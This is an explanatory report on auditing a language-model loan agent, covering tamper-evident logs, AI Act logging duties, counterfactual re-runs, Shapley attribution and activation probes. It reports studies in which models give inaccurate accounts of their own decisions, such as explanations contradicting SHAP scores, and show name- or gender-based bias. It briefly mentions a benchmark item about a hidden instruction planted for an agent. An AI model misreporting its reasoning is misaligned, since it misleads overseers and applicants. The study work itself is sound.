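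Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later consider unsuitable for the customer. Investigators would need to know which model, prompt and settings were in use on the day of the recommendation, and who had authorised them. In many organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and emails.

In the proposed design, existing software automatically reports each event to an audit trail, such as when the bank deploys a model or changes a setting. Staff add their decisions to the same trail, including approvals, exceptions to normal controls, and formal statements such as confirmation that the bank may use a dataset. Each entry records the time, the person or system responsible, and identifiers for the model and deployment. If the loan record contains the same identifiers, an investigator could find that the head of credit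 approved version 12 on condition that an officer decides all loans over 10,000 euros.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version but did not test it in a real investigation. For live requests, it stores hashes of the request and response with at most a short preview, so the bank would have to keep the full text elsewhere.

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. The audit trail calculates each entry's hash from its content together with the previous entry's hash. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, use the same link for records of automated bargaining and write it as

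hᵢ = H(cᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁),

where cᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. With invented hashes, shortened to three characters, part of the loan record would look like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit bureau reports 3 missed payments | GENESIS | 7c1 |
| 2 | Agent's written reasoning | 7c1 | e04 |
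| 3 | "Refuse" | e04 | 92b |

Suppose an employee changes the bureau's figure from 3 to 4 after the applicant complains. The first entry's hash changes to, say, 5d8, but the second entry still contains the old hash, 7c1, so anyone who recalculates the chain will discover the change. To hide it, the employee would have to recalculate every later hash as well.

Someone with full control of the log could do that, or could delete the last few entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. The bank therefore needs to deposit the latest hash regularly with someone outside its control. Ojewale and colleagues suggest an external timestamping service, while Roy and Singh suggest a public blockchain. The outside party receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about the applicant.

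The chain shows whether anyone altered an entry after the system wrote it, but not whether the entry was true. If the agent counted the transfer to the sister as a loan repayment, the chain preserves that mistake. It would also preserve a false entry that an employee made at the time, and it cannot reveal an event that nobody logged.

### Records that suppliers hold

The bank may be unable to fill in some lines of its record because it rents the model and other parts of the system. Suppliers update or replace hosted models, and Jankov and Piernot warn that a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. If the bank's software requests only the supplier's "latest" model, its log may record two different models under the same name. The supplier may also withhold the model's full written reasoning and the list of changes to the model.

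Ojewale and colleagues propose a partial solution for cases where a supplier will not share its logs. The supplier publishes a signed reference to an entry in its records, with a few harmless details such as the model version and the hash of the model file. An auditor can then confirm that the bank's record and the supplier's refer to the same model. The applicant gains little directly, since the reference does not reveal the withheld reasoning, but it would help a court or regulator that can order the supplier to disclose that reasoning.

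The contract is the bank's best chance to get more from the supplier. It should require the supplier to identify the exact model version in every response, announce changes in advance, and keep a dated list of them. It should also specify who stores the full reasoning, for how long, and how quickly the supplier must hand it over, since the bank normally has only a month to answer a request under the GDPR. If a supplier won't release the reasoning under any conditions, the bank needs to know that before it chooses the model.

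Article 25(4) of the AI Act, as reworded by the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, 2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own loan agent is therefore a provider as well as a deployer, and can rely on this article when it negotiates with the model's supplier. If the bank buys a finished agent instead, the agreement is between the agent's vendor and the vendor's suppliers, so the bank cannot rely on the article.

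### Logging duties under the AI Act

Three further articles cover the logs. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, monitoring the product after its release, and monitoring its operation. These purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affects. The European Commission's *Article 12* page shows that the only detailed list of minimum log contents applies to certain biometric systems. A credit agent could arguably comply without storing every item in the loan record.

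Under Article 19, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must keep the automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) imposes the same duty on deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's own control, so neither requires the bank to keep reasoning it never received. They do not bind the supplier of the underlying model unless it is also the provider or deployer of the high-risk system. Banks subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

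The provider must at least describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, according to datenschutz notizen, a data protection blog.

The Omnibus postponed these duties for credit systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review confirms. The bank has to keep adequate records before then, because other laws already require it to explain its decisions.

### Keeping enough without keeping too much

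The full record of this run contains months of bank statements, a letter about a hospital stay, and the names of people the applicant exchanged money with, including the sister. The GDPR requires the bank to collect no more personal data than it needs and to delete the data once it no longer needs them. But any deletion can remove something the applicant might later need to challenge the refusal.

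Removing unnecessary data before the agent sees it can reduce the conflict. Navaie describes a software gate that checks the purpose and destination of every outgoing tool call and whether each field is necessary. The gate then allows the call, removes some of its fields or blocks it, and logs the result. For the loan, the gate would send the credit bureau the applicant's name and date of birth but hold back the letter. The record would be smaller, and it could show that the bureau never received any health data.

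Removing data only from the log is much worse than removing it before the run. If the agent reads the payers' names and the log omits them, the bank can no longer test whether a name affected the decision. Removing names before the run may still cause a problem, because a payee's name could be the only clue that a standing order goes to a relative and not to a lender.

The bank must also decide when to delete the record. The AI Act's six months are a minimum, and data protection law can override them. If the bank deleted the record after six months, an applicant who complained in the seventh would find nothing left. It makes more sense to keep the full record until the applicant can no longer bring a complaint or claim, and then delete the documents. That deadline varies between countries. The bank can keep entries about model versions and approvals for longer, since they need not contain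 the applicant's data.

Deleting a document would break a hash chain that contains it, so the bank can store the documents separately and put only their hashes in the chain. Someone could still recover a short deleted entry, such as "3 missed payments", by calculating the hashes for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matched the one in the chain. The bank should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and delete that number together with the entry. The bank must also delete the data from summaries, temporary copies and suppliers' systems. Navaie accepts a delay for backups, provided the bank deletes the data again whenever it restores one.

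### What a complete record leaves open

A complete record can rule out some explanations. If it shows that the agent never received a note about last year's refusal during the run, that note cannot have directly influenced the agent. The record cannot show which of the inputs the agent did receive had the most influence. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another, and the same is true of a decision record.

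The record shows that the agent had received the hospital letter, the list of debts, the bureau's reply and every name on the bank statements before it refused the loan. It also includes what the agent wrote about some of them. The bank can therefore tell the applicant that the agent processed the letter and recorded two of the three missed payments as explained. The record does not show whether the agent would still have refused the loan if the letter had explained all three.

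## Re-running the case with changed facts

The bank can find out whether a different hospital letter would have changed the decision by changing the letter and running the agent again. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining automated decisions through counterfactuals of this kind. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 a year and tells them it would have granted the loan at £45,000.

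Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as one that names the values that led to a result and gives other values that would have led to a different one if "all other variables had remained constant". Ideally, the new values differ as little as possible from the original ones. They also suggest giving several counterfactuals, because the person may not be able to make the smallest change. These explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

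Producing a counterfactual doesn't require knowing how the model works internally, so a bank that rents its model can still do it. But a counterfactual describes only how the system behaves, and that behaviour may be unreasonable. If the agent refused the loan because of the payers' names, "with other names, you would have got the loan" would be a valid counterfactual.

The definition assumes a fixed list of variables and one result for each set of values. Neither assumption holds for a language-model agent, because its facts are spread across documents and the same file can lead to different decisions.

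### How to change one fact

The bank can test a fact in five steps.

1. Restore the recorded model version, prompt, settings, documents and tool replies.
2. Make a second version of the file with one fact changed wherever it appears.
3. Run each version many times, for example 20.
4. Alternate between the versions, so that any change at the supplier affects both equally.
5. Compare how often the agent refuses each version.

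The bank needs to run the unchanged file repeatedly as a baseline. If the agent now approves it in most runs, either the model has changed since September or the original refusal was an unlikely result.

The repeat runs also need the same prompt as the original. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models whether they would hire a candidate. The models answered yes 15% to 40% less often when they also had to give reasons, depending on the names and the rest of the prompt. A bank that adds "explain your decision" to its repeat runs is testing a different decision from the original.

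Changing one fact is harder in free text than on a form. The missed payments appear in the credit bureau's reply and the hospital letter, and perhaps on the bank statements as returned direct debits. If the bank edits only the bureau's reply, the letter will still contain an apology for missed payments that the bureau has no record of, and the agent might refuse the loan because the file looks unreliable. If the bank edits all the documents, it changes more than one fact, because the letter loses its purpose and payments made on time would have left less money in the account. The bank should keep the edited documents with the results so that others can judge whether the comparison was fair.

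An edit can also affect the agent through its wording alone. To check for this, the bank can rephrase the letter without changing its facts and run that version too. If rephrasing shifts the refusal rate as much as the factual edit did, the bank cannot attribute the factual edit's effect to the changed fact.

The bank should also replay the recorded replies from the agent's tools, because a new query to the credit bureau might return newer data. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) recommends recorded outputs or snapshots for this purpose. However, a changed file may prompt a query that the agent did not make the first time. Without the letter, for example, the agent might ask for a longer payment history. The bank then has to query the live service or invent a reply, and should note which it did.

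### Why the same file can lead to different decisions

One cause is sampling. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With temperature T, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum covers all possible tokens. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 64% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. Once the model has picked a less likely token, everything it generates afterwards builds on that choice. In an agent, the difference can change an action. In another of their examples, a customer service agent might look up an order in one run and pass the case to a human in the next.

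Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the top token, identical inputs often give different outputs in practice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

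The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, these small differences can build up until the model picks a different token. A loan decision could therefore depend on how busy the provider's servers were.

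Suppliers also change models and the systems that run them. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured the combined effect in October 2026. He or she sent 70 requests to seven commercial models, each through two services, and repeated every request five times on each of two days. The models assessed whether documents about a blood glucose meter satisfied a requirement. In 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service, at least one request received different answers. On a single day, the number of such requests ranged from 0 to 18 out of 70.

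The available settings did not prevent this. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected a temperature of zero, and four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave consistent answers within each day but changed one or two of them overnight, although its version name stayed the same.

Other systems vary less. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five "decision models", which return a choice and its probability, on the same questions twice. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so in 96% of cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one such model assessed the same answers five times, and its verdict changed only when its average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. If loan agents behave similarly, the variation will mostly affect applicants with borderline cases.

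A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can remove most of the variation by using software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. With this software, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. Suzuki found that the answer changed for five of the 70 requests without the software, while the output was identical in every run with it. A test with eight simultaneous senders took 18% longer with the software on. Identical output also required keeping the same hardware.

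How much deterministic inference slows a model depends on the implementation. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with deterministic inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a later version, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 34% for that version.

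If an agent's output is reproducible, the bank can repeat a refusal exactly, but the decision may still have been close. An agent that gives the same answer 20 times out of 20 might have given the opposite one if the applicant had phrased a sentence differently. The bank can test how stable the decision is by rewording the application without changing its facts and running the agent again.

### Twenty runs of each version

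Suppose the bank tests the missed payments and the hospital letter, and gets the following invented results.

| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs | Refusal rate | Difference from the unchanged file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 90% | – |
| Without the missed payments | 9 | 45% | 45 points lower |
| Without the hospital letter | 19 | 95% | 5 points higher |

To see how much of a difference could be chance, the bank can calculate an approximate 95% margin of error. For refusal rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, it is

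1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For the missed payments, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20) ≈ 0.25, or 25 percentage points. The true difference is therefore probably between 20 and 70 points. The estimate is rough, but the missed payments clearly made a refusal more likely. Halving the margin would take four times as many runs.

The margin of error for the letter is about 16 points, so the 5-point difference could easily be chance. The agent approved the loan in only three of these 40 runs, twice with the letter and once without it, which is as evenly as three approvals can split. The bank would need about 210 runs of each version to reduce the margin to 5 points.

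The result also does not show that the agent ignored the letter. The refusal rate was already 90%, so removing a letter in the applicant's favour could raise it by at most 10 percentage points. The bank would learn more by testing the letter in a version of the case with lower debts, where refusals and approvals are closer to even.

Without the missed payments, the agent approved the loan in 11 of 20 runs, even though debt payments were still 45% of income. It evidently does not treat the 40% limit as binding. The bank needs to know this, but it should not promise the applicant a loan based on those 11 approvals, because its written policy would still require a refusal.

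Changing one fact at a time can also miss a reason. In the rules engine, either the debts or the missed payments alone lead to a refusal, so removing just one would not change the decision, and neither would seem to matter. The bank has to remove both together to see their effect. Two facts give four versions of the case to run, but ten give 1,024, or 20,480 runs at 20 per version. In practice, the bank has to choose a few combinations to test, and the agent's written reasoning is a sensible place to find them.

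### What "the reason" means when decisions vary

The agent approved the unchanged file in two of the 20 runs, so the applicant might have received the loan on the same facts. The repeat runs show which facts made a refusal likely, but even together with the record, they do not establish that the missed payments caused the refusal on 14 September.

If the measured rates are exact, the agent would refuse the loan in 90 of 100 runs with the missed payments, and in 45 of the same 100 runs without them. Removing the missed payments would therefore turn at least 45 of the 90 refusals into approvals. It could turn at most 55, because only 55 runs end in approval without the missed payments. The chance that the missed payments were decisive in the original run is therefore between 50% (45/90) and about 61% (55/90), and the small sample makes even this range uncertain. The bank can say that the missed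 payments made a refusal much more likely, but not that the applicant would have received the loan without them.

If the agent had refused the unchanged file in only 10 of 20 runs, the facts would explain why the case was close, but the refusal itself would be due to chance. The bank should tell the applicant this, even if doing so is awkward, and have a loan officer decide the case.

An agent can give different reasons for the same decision when a case is rerun. In Suzuki's study, Claude Opus 5.5, used through Anthropic's own service, gave answers that differed between runs for 11 of the 70 requests on the first day, but the passages it cited differed for 23. In five runs on one requirement, it answered "Satisfied" once and "Not satisfied" once, based on different studies in the same document, and "Cannot determine" three times. The bank should therefore not copy the reasoning from a repeat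 run into its explanation of the original refusal.

### Checking a reason the agent gave

The bank can use the same method to test the agent's written reasoning. It changes a factor that the agent cited as decisive, runs the agent again, and checks whether the agent behaves as the reasoning implied. This is a test of self-consistency, which Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define as a required relationship between a model's responses to related inputs. A function scores the responses, for example 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not.

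Suppose the agent had written that it accepted the letter, disregarded the missed payments and refused the loan only because of the debts. If that were true, lowering the debts should reduce refusals, and removing the missed payments should make little difference. In the invented results, removing the missed payments cut the refusal rate from 90% to 45%. The agent's account was therefore at best incomplete, and the bank could not tell the applicant that the missed payments did not count.

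Pres and colleagues also discuss changes that should have no effect, which they call invariances. For example, changing the applicant's name should not affect the refusal rate. If it does, the name influenced the decision, whether or not the agent's reasoning mentioned it.

An agent can pass a test of this kind for the wrong reason. If the bank lowers the debts by deleting the transfer to the applicant's sister, it also removes her name from the statements. If the agent then refuses less often, the cause could be the lower debts, which would fit the reason it gave, or the missing name. The bank could check by leaving the transfer in place and changing only the name.

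### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

Asking the agent what would have changed its decision would take much less work than re-running the case. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether seven models could answer such questions. In one task, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers collected its predictions for all 1,920 combinations of age and education, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each one.

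When asked for any change that would reverse their prediction, the models gave one that worked 97% of the time on average. They succeeded only 36% of the time when asked for the smallest such change, and they usually failed because the change they suggested was too small to reverse the prediction.

The changes that worked were often uninformative. In another task, OpenAI's o3 had to say what would raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it described the largest house the task allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. The loan agent could likewise tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if they earned 20,000 euros a month and had no debts. If asked for the smallest change, it might suggest cutting the debt payments by 50 euros, but the applicant could do that and still be refused.

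Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own behaviour. It often wrote about the decision as if another system would make it.

These models are now old. More recent results look better, but they do not contradict Mayne's. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open-weight models classify texts and then edit them to reverse their own answer. On film reviews, with the simplest prompt, the edits reversed the answer 3% of the time for the smallest Llama model and 94% for the largest Qwen model. The study measured how close each edit was to the original text, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

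They also asked the models to list the words behind their answer before editing the text. This generally made the edits smaller and closer to the reasons people had marked, but it did not consistently make them succeed more often, so a counterfactual can look more convincing without being more accurate. On film reviews, the success rate fell from 94% to 83% for the largest Qwen model and rose from 82% to 89% for the largest Llama model.

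The bank can still ask the model for suggestions, provided it tests each one in a new run. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that a model's answer to the changed input depends heavily on whether its original answer is still in the conversation. If the bank asks "would you now approve?" in the same session, it will not learn how the agent would treat a new application.

### One person's case and an audit of many

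Audits also change facts and compare results, but they cover many people. New York City's Local Law 144, for instance, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Gerszberg and colleagues ran a study of this type on seven older models, using 120 real résumés and changing only the names or pronouns. On average, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but most offered women lower pay.

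An audit can find influences that are too weak to detect in 20 repeat runs. In the study of synthetic loan applications described earlier, membership of a minority religion raised one model's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 applications. For a single applicant with a refusal rate of about 90%, the bank would need about 500 runs of each version to bring the margin of error down to 3.7 points.

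But an audit cannot show that a bias decided one person's case. Suppose an employer's system invites 500 of 1,000 men to interview, and 540 when the same résumés carry women's names. If chance played no part, at least 40 of the 500 rejected men would have been invited under a woman's name, but the audit does not identify them. For any one rejected man, it shows only a probability of at least 40/500 = 8% that his name made the difference. He could use the audit as grounds to ask the employer to re-run his own application under other names.

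A clean audit does not rule out bias in an individual decision either. If the system had invited 500 candidates under each set of names, it might still have rejected 60 men because of their names and invited 60 others because of theirs. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 research records twice under the same conditions. It kept similar totals, 493 and 509, but the two runs disagreed on 94 records.

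An audit can also miss a bias. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated their automated search for bias five times on one model's loan decisions, they found an effect of gender every time but of minority ethnicity only twice. An audit that compares approval rates by gender and ethnicity is also unlikely to reveal that the agent counted one applicant's transfer to a sister as a loan repayment.

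## Measuring the influence of inputs, steps and internal states

Re-running the case with one fact changed shows how often the agent then refuses. The bank may also need to know how much each fact contributed to the decision, since American law requires it to give the principal reasons. Attribution methods provide this information as a score or a trace. Some compare the outcome with and without particular inputs. Others search the log of the run for the step that introduced a figure or rule, or examine the numbers inside the language model as it produces the decision.

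### Dividing a refusal between two reasons

The simplest score for an input is the change in the outcome when the bank removes it. This score fails in the rules engine, where either the debts or the missed payments alone are enough for a refusal. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, removing one input leaves the outcome at 1, so each input scores 1 − 1 = 0.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory and underlies SHAP, also takes account of what an input does when other inputs are absent. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, apply it to language models. For input i, it is

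φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs without i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the outcome when only the inputs in S are present. The sum covers every possible S. The result is the average change that input i makes if someone adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order.

The two reasons, the debts and the missed payments, can be added in only two orders. In either order, the first reason changes the outcome from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each reason therefore has a Shapley value of (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = ½, and the two values add up to 1, which represents the refusal.

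These Shapley values of ½ can still mislead the applicant. Naudot and colleagues give an example in which the outcome occurs only if both inputs are present. A bank with such a policy would refuse only people who had both high debts and missed payments. Removing either reason would secure the loan, so each would score 1 by removal, but each would again have a Shapley value of ½. The applicant would need to fix only one problem under that policy, but needs to fix both under the actual policy. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so the bank would also have to report the removal scores to distinguish the two policies.

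### Shapley values for the agent

An agent may reach different decisions on the same file across runs, so the bank can use the refusal rate as the outcome. Suppose it runs the agent 20 times on each of four versions of the file. The first two rates below are the invented ones from the earlier test, and the other two are new.

| Version of the file | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| High debts and missed payments | 90% |
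| High debts only | 45% |
| Missed payments only | 60% |
| Neither | 10% |

The missed payments add 45 points when the debts are high (90 − 45) and 50 points when they are not (60 − 10), so their Shapley value is the average, 47.5 points. The debts add 30 points with the missed payments and 35 without them, so their Shapley value is 32.5 points. The two values add up to the 80-point difference between the last version and the first.

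The missed payments appear to be the principal reason, but 80 runs are too few to be sure. With two inputs, the gap between the Shapley values equals the gap between the two middle rows, 60 − 45 = 15 points. The margin of error for that gap is about 31 points, so the order could easily be reversed. A bank that reported only the two scores would hide this uncertainty.

In the table, the values add up exactly because the bank measured each rate once and reused it wherever the formula needed it. Naudot and colleagues show that the values may not add up if the software starts new runs for every comparison. Averaging more runs reduces the discrepancy but doesn't remove it. They recommend storing and reusing results, but warn that this can make the system look less random than it is.

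To reduce the number of runs, Naudot and colleagues also tried varying only a few neighbouring inputs at a time and leaving the rest of the file unchanged. Ten inputs in overlapping groups of three need at most 64 versions of the file instead of 1,024. But if the debts and the missed payments are far apart in the file, no group contains both. In the rules engine, each would then keep the outcome at 1 while the other was varied, so both would score zero again.

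An input can get a Shapley value of zero either because it never makes a difference or because its effects cancel out. For example, the hospital letter might lower the refusal rate by 10 percentage points when the file contains missed payments, but raise it by 10 when there are none to explain and the letter looks suspicious. Its average effect would be zero, even though it helped this applicant.

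*Shapley in Context* (2026) is more favourable to the method. It finds that baseline Shapley values, which replace an absent input with a neutral value, satisfy a set of axioms based on financial knowledge when a language model assesses financial text. It concludes that the scores are reliable for comparing inputs within a model and the same input across models. But axioms of this kind apply only to the inputs that someone chose to score. If the bank chooses debts, missed payments and the letter, the payers' names get no score, however much they influenced the agent.

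### SHAP scores and the model's own account

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, used SHAP to check what language models claimed about their own credit assessments. Their data covered about 396,000 repaid or defaulted loans that the American platform LendingClub issued between 2007 and 2016. Three small open models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) received 21 facts about a loan and estimated the probability of full repayment. For comparison, the researchers trained LightGBM, a conventional scoring model, on the same data.

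LightGBM predicted repayment best, scoring 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemma scored 0.67, Llama 0.65 and Qwen 0.61. The researchers then calculated SHAP scores for 250 loans. The table gives the importance of five facts. LendingClub's grades run from A to G, and each has five sub-grades.

| Fact | LightGBM | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
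| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Length of loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

All four models relied on the borrower's credit grade and income, but the language models made much less use of the length of the loan than LightGBM did. A high interest rate also lowered the language models' estimates of repayment, while it raised LightGBM's. The interest rate and the sub-grade probably carry much of the same information, in which case a SHAP score for either one is hard to interpret without the other.

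The researchers obtained the models' own explanations by asking them whether each fact would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. All three models answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio counts against a borrower. The SHAP scores agreed for Llama and Qwen, but for Gemma high ratios pushed the estimate of repayment up. If a bank used a model that behaved like Gemma and told an applicant that a ratio of 45% had counted against them, the reason would sound sensible, but the ratio would actually have counted in their favour.

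AlMarri and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the models' explanations often fail to match the SHAP scores. The detailed results support this less strongly than the abstract implies. They cover two facts (the debt ratio and the sub-grade) for three models, and only Gemma's answer on the debt ratio clearly conflicts with its SHAP scores. The question about each fact was also general, so the comparison did not test explanations of individual borrowers' results.

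The SHAP scores are approximations too. For each loan, the software added the 21 facts in only four orders and filled in absent facts from five typical loans. The substituted facts can produce combinations that no lender would offer, such as a grade A loan at 25% interest, and the model's responses to these combinations affect the scores. Even this shortened calculation took about 440 model calls per loan. If the bank repeated each call 20 times to allow for random variation, it would need 8,800 calls per loan. For an agent, each call would be a complete run.

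### Tracing an action to an earlier step

The applicant may have a narrower question than which fact mattered most, such as where the bank got the figure of 900 euros. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for answering such questions. It takes the log of a run, one of the agent's actions and a question in plain English. It returns the step where the relevant rule or information first took effect and the later steps that carried it to the action.

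One action can have several sources. When an airline's agent cancels a reservation, the decision to cancel may come from a policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first message. A method that identifies only the most important step would leave out the other sources.

The researchers use small open models as proxies, so they don't need access to the model that ran the agent. They follow four steps for each proxy.

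1. The software gives the log to the proxy and asks it to choose between the action the agent took and an alternative without the disputed element. For the loan, the alternative might be to calculate the debt ratio without committing to 900 euros.
2. It measures how strongly the proxy prefers the real action, and how sensitive that preference is to each token in the log.
3. It multiplies each token's sensitivity by exp(R/τ), where R measures how similar the token is to the question and τ controls how much that similarity counts.
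4. It adds up the results for each step of the log, divides by the square root of the number of tokens so that long documents do not win automatically, and ranks the steps.

Three proxy models, each with two to three billion parameters, rank the steps. All three ranked the same step first for 38% of the questions, and that step was correct in 77% of those cases. When their top-ranked steps differ, a slightly larger model picks the source from the steps that at least one proxy ranked in its top three.

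To test the method, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about simulated runs, mostly in customer service. The questions ask which policy an action was based on, where a value came from, how an earlier failure affected a later action, and what led to unsafe behaviour. In the main test of 1,041 questions, the method found the correct source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the four commercial models that read the log directly, found it 60.4% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and newer commercial models might do better.

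The averages conceal large differences between the types of question.

| Type of question | Version for the loan | Small proxies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | Which rule did the refusal rest on? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of a value | Where did the 900 euros come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Earlier failure | Which failed query led the agent to ask the credit bureau again? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
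| Unsafe behaviour | Which document contained a hidden instruction to the agent? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The proxies were least accurate at finding where a value came from, which is what this applicant most needs to know. In 73% of those errors, they chose a later step that repeated the value. In one run, an agent found the postcode 77242 in a customer's old order and used it twice. The method identified the first use as the source instead of the old order. In the loan case, it might identify the sentence where the agent compares 900 euros with the applicant's income, instead of the bank statements that show the transfer to the sister.

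For some questions, the correct source is debatable. GPT-5.6 drafted the reference answers, and people checked them. At least one of two reviewers flagged 17.6% of the answers because another step could plausibly be the source. When Liu and colleagues left out those questions, the proxies' lead shrank to 2.5 points (70.4% against 67.9%). When each type of question counted equally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly ahead on this smaller set, at 66.4% against 65.0%.

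Liu and colleagues state that the method traces the visible history of a run and does not identify causes inside the model that acted. It cannot identify them because the sensitivities measured in step 2 are those of the proxies. If two agents built on different models left identical logs, the method would return identical traces, even if one agent had reacted to the payers' names and the other had not. In a further test, some proxies that were poor at predicting the agent's actions found sources better than the agent's own model did. Doing this task well is therefore more like reading a log carefully than knowing the model that made the decision.

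A trace is still useful to the applicant if the log contains the mistake. An employee could search the loan agent's five steps by hand and find the transfer. The benchmark's logs typically contain more than 20 steps before the action, and a bank with thousands of runs that long would benefit from software that suggests where to look. Liu and colleagues advise using its output to support human judgement, not replace it.

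### Reading and changing a model's internal states

To find out what influenced the model itself, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A probe is a simple calculation that detects whether the activations contain particular information, such as an applicant's gender. It can show that the information was available during a run, but not that the model used it.

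Changing a model's activations and observing whether its output changes is a direct test of whether the model uses the information they represent. In the hiring study, Karvonen and Marks set the parts of the activations that represent race and gender to a neutral midpoint, which cut the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test. An employer that runs its own model could make the same change and re-run one candidate's application repeatedly. A lower rejection rate would be evidence that the candidate's race or gender had affected the decision, although the edit might also remove related information.

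In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) both read a model's activations and intervened on them. For each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how activations at a given layer affect the chance that the model will produce it then or later, averaged across 1,000 texts. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses these averages to turn the model's activations on a new text into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce.

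Claude was given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Before it answered "8", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the text nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed to "6". This is strong evidence that the model used "spider" to reach "8". Across 50 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

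Another experiment tested a simple decision, in which the model had to repeat or change its previous choice depending on whether the last result had made it "happy" or "sad". The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch" before the answer, and swapping these representations reversed the choice. A bank with the same access could look for concepts such as "debt" or "foreign" just before the agent refuses, swap or remove them, and see whether it still refuses.

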